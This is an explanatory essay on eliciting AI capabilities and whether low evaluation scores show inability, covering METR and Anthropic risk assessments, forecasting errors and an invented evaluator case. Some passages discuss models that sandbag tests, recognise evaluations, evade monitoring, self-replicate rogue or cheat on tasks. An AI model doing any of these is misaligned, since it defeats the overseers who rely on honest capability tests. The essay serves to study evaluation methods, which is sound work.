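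This conversion can easily go wrong because the same technique can have very different effects on different tasks. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, had a gain of more than 20 on mathematics and factual questions but did not improve significantly at translation. The measure is meaningless for many agent tasks. A model that cannot run commands will not break into a server however much text it trains on, so no value of *C*′ matches what a scaffold adds. Multiplying the gains of several techniques probably also exaggerates their combined effect.

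Gains can also vary with model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function of compute when it compares training methods. An evaluator who measures a threefold gain on a small model can't assume the same gain on a model a hundred times larger.

Later work has tried to measure and forecast these gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models had a compute-equivalent gain of around ten on three tests of science and mathematics. That advance alone would have used up many margins. SaferAI, which works on risk assessment, extended Davidson and colleagues' analysis to estimate how quickly such gains grow over time, but called its estimates very rough and the data insufficient. It recommended studying how techniques combine and testing models directly on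 dangerous tasks instead of relying on compute-equivalent gain.

Forecasting scores directly has not been much more reliable. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 66% on Cybench's hacking exercises, but the 2025 result was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median forecast in the survey Epoch AI describes was lower still, at 62%. On SWE-bench Verified, both forecasts were several points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out recent advances in using inference compute and might be too cautious. Much of the progress came from new models, so these errors don't measure how far elicitation improved for any one model. But they suggest that a forecast for hacking tasks can be off by 16 points within a year.

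It is also hard to predict which failures better training will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* tested whether models improve most on problems they can almost solve, using several signals such as how often the model already succeeded. For problems that the models rarely solved, these signals captured less than half of what was predictable about which ones would improve. An evaluator therefore shouldn't reduce the margin just because the model's failures look far from success.

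### An invented case, from first score to conclusion

In December 2026, a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone with $1,000 and public tools find flaws in software. People can use the model only through the developer's servers. Before testing, the evaluator writes down the claim that until 30 June 2027, such a person's agent will solve fewer than 40% of 100 chosen tasks, even with the model's refusals removed. Based on the previous model, the evaluator estimates a 30% chance that this claim is false.

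The first agent scores 15% on a separate set of 60 development tasks. The transcripts show a missing package and many runs in which the agent stopped early to offer further help. Fixing both problems raises the score to 21%. A better scaffold raises it to 24%, and increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises it to 29%. Light fine-tuning on solved exercises brings it to 31%. Three further changes, to the prompt, the tools and how the agent manages its memory, have no measurable effect.

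The evaluator now considers stopping. No spurious failures remain, the evaluator has worked on every major type of failure, and the work has cost far more than $1,000. But the last doubling of the compute budget still raised the score by one point. The evaluator decides to stop and include that point in the margin.

The agent scores 29% on the 100 test tasks, with five runs per task and a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 33%. A second team builds its own scaffold and scores 30% after two weeks.

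The evaluator sets the margin by rerunning three older models with methods published up to six months after their original tests. The models' scores rise by two, three and six points. The evaluator takes the largest gain and adds one point in case token prices halve. Adding these seven points to the top of the confidence interval gives 40%, so the evaluator can't support the claim that the score will stay below 40%.

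The evaluator then shortens the claim to end on 31 March 2027. Four months of better methods might add four points instead of six, which gives 33 + 4 + 1 = 38%. The evaluator has to report this change, because readers should know that the longer claim failed.

Nine of ten control models scored high under the same procedure. The evaluator uses a detection rate of 0.8 rather than 0.9, because controls are easier to elicit than ordinary models and both teams used the same fine-tuning data. With *p* = 0.3, the probability that the model has the capability is about 8%. The shorter claim would justify a slightly lower *p*, but the evaluator cautiously leaves it unchanged.

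Other people might choose different inputs, so the evaluator also calculates the result for a range of them:

| Probability before the test | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% | 17% | 9% |

The conclusion reads:

> Before 31 March 2027, someone with $1,000 and public tools is unlikely to get this model to solve 40% of these 100 tasks, even with its refusals removed. The model solved 29% in our test (95% confidence interval 25–33%), with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. We added five percentage points to allow for better methods and cheaper tokens. We estimate about an 8% chance that the model has the capability, though other reasonable assumptions give between 1% and 29%. We could not support the same claim up to 30 June. Our conclusion does not cover anyone who obtains the weights and fine-tunes the model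 on private data.

If someone publishes a scaffold in February that raises the model's score to 42%, the evaluator should record a missed detection and use a lower *s* for the next model.

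## The dispute over whether low scores can show inability

The evaluator in the hypothetical case estimated an 8% chance that the model had the capability. Some researchers would reject any such number because they think a failed test is hardly evidence of inability. Others would accept it for a claim about one kind of attacker, if the evaluator matched that attacker's effort and left a safety margin. A third group thinks a safety argument should rest on several kinds of support, with a low score as only one of them, because scores rise as models improve.

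### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model can do at least that much, but after a failure the evaluator has no principled way to tell whether the elicitation could have been better. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might still produce a success.

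Their main example is a test of models' ability to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the space a program has set aside for it. On Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

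Barnett and Thiergart also point to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to learn a skill from text in its input. Suppose an attack needs four skills and a model has three. The model fails every test of the whole attack, but during a real attack it might learn the fourth skill from a manual it finds online. They think even a model that narrowly fails at all four could plausibly reach the required level this way.

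The Naptime result shows how much a weak test can understate a model's capability, but it is less informative about thorough tests. METR's scaffolding work on GPT-4 started from a reasonable baseline and added only eight points. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed evaluation is not "on its own" strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. That is right if nobody has estimated the test's detection rate, but a low score does count against the capability if that rate is high.

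Those who doubt that low scores can show inability could answer that a new model might have abilities that none of the usual methods reveal, even if those methods worked well on control models. The dispute is therefore about whether an evaluator's past success at finding abilities predicts success with the next model.

The argument that scores are only lower bounds on capability gains some support each time outsiders beat an evaluator's score by a wide margin, and it gets weaker each time they try hard and fail.

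Evaluators also can't assume that a model makes full use of what they give it. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* describes agents given a limited supply of data labels. As the supply grew, the agents used more labels in total but a smaller share of those available. The researchers responded with scaffolds that push the agent to use the rest. So even when a test report lists a generous limit, the model may not have tried everything the limit allowed.

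Barnett and Thiergart are even more doubtful about using a low score as evidence about future models. Developers often test for *precursors*, easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If the precursor is missing, they treat further training as safe until the next test. This works only if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is larger than the progress models make between tests. Suppose the precursor is a time horizon of 4 hours, the dangerous ability is a horizon of 16 hours, and horizons double every 45 days. Models would cross the gap in 90 days, so a developer who tests every six months could miss the warning. More frequent tests would fix that, but they wouldn't help if both abilities appeared together, for example because one improvement in elicitation unlocked them both.

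### Claims about a particular attacker

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse, evaluators need to know only what people could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Evaluators could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They can get an advantage by testing versions without safety training and by fine-tuning models that customers can only use as shipped. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, so an inability claim that relies on it also relies on the developer's security.

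They thought it extremely likely that the 2024 evaluations fell short of this standard. Their criticism applies to the tests in use then and leaves open whether better tests could meet the standard.

METR's elicitation guidelines similarly call for a score that represents what people could probably get from the model with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". The evaluator still has to judge which methods are plausible, and that judgement can be wrong.

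Reinforcement learning may have made it easier to show that a model lacks an ability. Developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as repairing software, and this brings out much of what the models can do on those tasks. An evaluator can use a model's score on them as a rough ceiling for its score on messier work. Suppose a model solves 70% of software tasks like those in its training, but only 40% of attack tasks that take people equally long. A cautious evaluator would assume that better elicitation could raise the second score to 70%. The evaluator could then claim that the model stays below 80%, but not that it stays below 60%. The method assumes that tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for the model, which is often untrue.

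An attacker's ability to elicit a model is the hardest part to bound, because a state's methods and best level of skill are secret. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this matters less while models are no better than people, since a state with skilled staff may find it easier to attack directly than to spend heavily on eliciting a model. The exception is a model that makes attacks cheap enough to run in huge numbers. As models improve, attackers have more reason to invest in elicitation, and evaluators have to put in more effort to support the same claim of inability.

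Strong elicitation can also be dangerous, because a scaffold good enough to show what an attacker could achieve would help that attacker. Publishing the scaffold adds to that danger, but keeping it private prevents outsiders from checking how good it is. Sharing it with a few independent reviewers is a sensible compromise, though the public then has to trust them.

### Low scores as one support among several

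An attacker's budget does not limit what a model can do when it acts on its own. A misaligned model might use its abilities more effectively than any human evaluator can elicit them. Fine-tuning may not help evaluators elicit these abilities, because nobody has training examples of attacks that no human has discovered. Developers and outside reviewers have increasingly combined capability tests with other evidence to assess these risks.

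Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that unknown, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that other forms of misalignment would probably be caught or contained before they caused a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

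An example with invented numbers shows why a safety argument might rest on more than a capability test. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have a dangerous capability (8% likely), to be misaligned in a way that leads it to use that capability (10%), and to get past the developer's monitoring (20%). If these are independent, the risk is 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If the next model certainly has the capability, the risk rises to 2%, which is still far lower than if the argument had rested on the capability test alone.

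But the supports are probably not independent, since a more capable model is also better at evading monitors. If monitoring misses 70% of such a model's harmful actions instead of 20%, the risk is 7%, more than 40 times the original figure. A model that recognises tests might also underperform on the capability test and behave well on the alignment test, so both tests could fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks.

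Safeguards can fail for ordinary reasons too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A safety argument that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong for those eleven months.

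METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* reflects the same shift away from relying mainly on low scores. METR proposes to study a developer's internal incidents, including whether training might hide evidence of worse misalignment, and to examine whether internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR still evaluates capabilities, and published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

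### o1: no upper bound

In 2024, METR declined to give an upper bound on the capabilities of o1-preview and o1-mini because many failures still looked fixable after roughly ten days of access. METR also thought the models were strong at reasoning and planning. A model that plans well but fails on a tool call is probably more capable than its score suggests.

In the system card for the full o1 model, OpenAI acknowledged that better scaffolding, more inference compute or fine-tuning would likely improve the model's performance. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that o1 had scored so poorly on many of OpenAI's safety tests that he would not take those tests seriously as measures of its ability. He also thought OpenAI might not have run many of them on the version it released. METR evaluated an earlier version of o1 and published the details on 31 January 2025, nearly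 two months after o1's release.

Barnett and Thiergart could cite this case in their favour, since a capable team looked for an upper bound and failed to find one. But METR mainly lacked time. It had identified specific faults, and with another month it could have fixed them and seen whether the scores stopped rising. METR's later bounds are also slightly more credible because it declined to give one here.

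### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: what METR used besides scores

In 2025, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5, and later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, posed a low risk of AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold and a low risk of *rogue replication*. In rogue replication, an AI system acquires the resources to run itself and evades attempts to shut it down. METR did not assess misuse or the newer model's alignment.

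The newer model had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then looked for ways in which this might be a serious underestimate:

| Possible problem | What METR did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tokens | Allowed 32 million per attempt | Only modest gains beyond 5 million |
| Weak scaffold | Tried Codex and a simple scaffold with context compaction | Both seemed to do worse, and Codex fell below one hour |
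| Harsh scoring | Counted cheating runs as successes | The horizon rose to 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Tasks too easy to register a higher score | Took the best agent's result on every task | A combined horizon of about 10 hours |
| Sandbagging | Read the model's reasoning | No evidence of it, but METR considered this check weak |

The scaffold comparison was imperfect because METR could not run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. The 10-hour figure is too high for any single agent, since it is based on whichever agent happened to succeed on each task. Still, METR tried several ways to raise the score, and none came close to changing its conclusion.

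OpenAI also assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. No outsider could have learned this from test results. The assurance helps address concerns about under-elicitation because OpenAI's staff know the model better than anyone. But it covers only known techniques with a drastic effect, and METR accepted it without verification. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication.

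METR extended the trend in time horizons to cover models that OpenAI might build over the next six months. It allowed for OpenAI already having similar models 60 days before the release, and used a high but plausible growth rate. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours. METR assumed there would be no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in training compute.

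METR then argued that agents with a 20-hour horizon would probably still not speed up research tenfold. If people have to spend 10% of the original working time reviewing an agent's code, the work can't go more than ten times faster, however quickly the agent writes. METR also noted that agents did worse in real settings than on benchmarks. They could solve hour-long programming problems and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

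Real-world failures have the same weakness as low test scores. An agent may mismanage a vending machine because it lacks the ability, or because nobody gave it a suitable scaffold. Such failures show how well people were using agents in 2025, but they are weaker evidence of how well a determined team could have used them.

The forecast's accuracy is unclear. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, just after the six months ended, but the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The lowest estimate is consistent with the forecast, and the highest is far above it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was finding these capabilities harder to measure as they grew. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, their score can no longer support an upper bound on their capabilities, however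 good the elicitation was.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. In October, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

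Anthropic had offered eight claims, but METR's agreement depended mostly on the one about capability. This is a problem if other evidence is meant to replace the capability argument as models improve, because that evidence has to be strong by the time the capability argument fails. The review was also a limited check on elicitation, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and produced no scores of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but did neither.

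METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but they show why readers need to know which threshold an inability claim refers to.

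Readers can't check much of the evidence behind those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Even people with full access could interpret much of the redacted material in several plausible ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

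METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February report, cites research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like Anthropic's. METR also thought the argument overlooked a possibility between "no danger" and "full automation", in which AI speeds up research substantially while people still do part of it.

### Weak elicitation and unclear thresholds in company reports

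In 2025, critics complained that AI companies published test results without explaining why the results meant their models were safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were close to its High threshold but did not explain how it knew o3 was still below that threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it had also said Opus 4 might be dangerous, so the comparison did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

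The same critics found signs of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 from the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two teams' scores for that model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. The number of attempts may also explain some of the difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores.

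These examples show that some published scores were too low, but they don't show that the models were dangerous. GPT-4 Turbo exploited every buffer overflow in the Naptime tests, but few people would say it had dangerous hacking skills. The companies' conclusions may have been right even where their evidence did not support them.

By late 2026, the complaint about missing explanations applied less to the leading companies. In its August report, Anthropic sets out its claims one by one, states their limitations and explains how it has changed its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI no longer had to defend an inability claim about Astra in cybersecurity. The complaint that outsiders can't judge the quality of the work still holds, because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's assessment.

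### An audit of academic papers

Academic papers also claim that models cannot do certain tasks, and they often attribute the inability to "AI" in general. Someone who reads that AI fails at medical diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small, cheap model with no tools. *Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026, measures how common this is.

The researchers searched a database of academic papers for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model". Of 112,303 results from 2022 to early 2026, they kept 18,574 that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They used a language model to extract details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. They then compared each paper's best model with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines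 many benchmarks into one scale.

The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about eight points apart. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% of full texts specified whether it was on.

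The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers did not report their test dates, so the audit estimated them. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may also choose their models more carefully, so the true median for the whole sample could lie anywhere between 3.52 points and the audit's main estimate. The audit's search also missed an estimated 40% of relevant papers on the main topics it checked.

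*Frontier Lag* calculates how several small shortfalls might combine. If a test loses 5% of performance to each of nine factors, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting, and the losses compound, it captures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what the model can do. In an example based on published scores, a test captures only about 12% of the best available performance. The researchers warn that the losses are not really independent, since a better scaffold can make up for a weaker prompt. Some of the factors also include a change of model (the scaffold factor compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the 12% does not measure under-elicitation alone.

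The audit did not rerun any tests. A study's conclusion about an old model may still hold for new ones, and only a replication would show whether it does. The researchers propose a 13-item checklist for reporting details such as the model version, test date and tools, which would at least let readers see which model failed and under what conditions.

*Frontier Lag* says METR showed in 2024 that differences due to elicitation are "much larger" than differences between model versions, but METR's GPT-4 experiment from that year doesn't support this. The effect of elicitation was about as large as that of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 if elicitation includes the developer's post-training, and much smaller if it includes only what an evaluator can add to a finished model.
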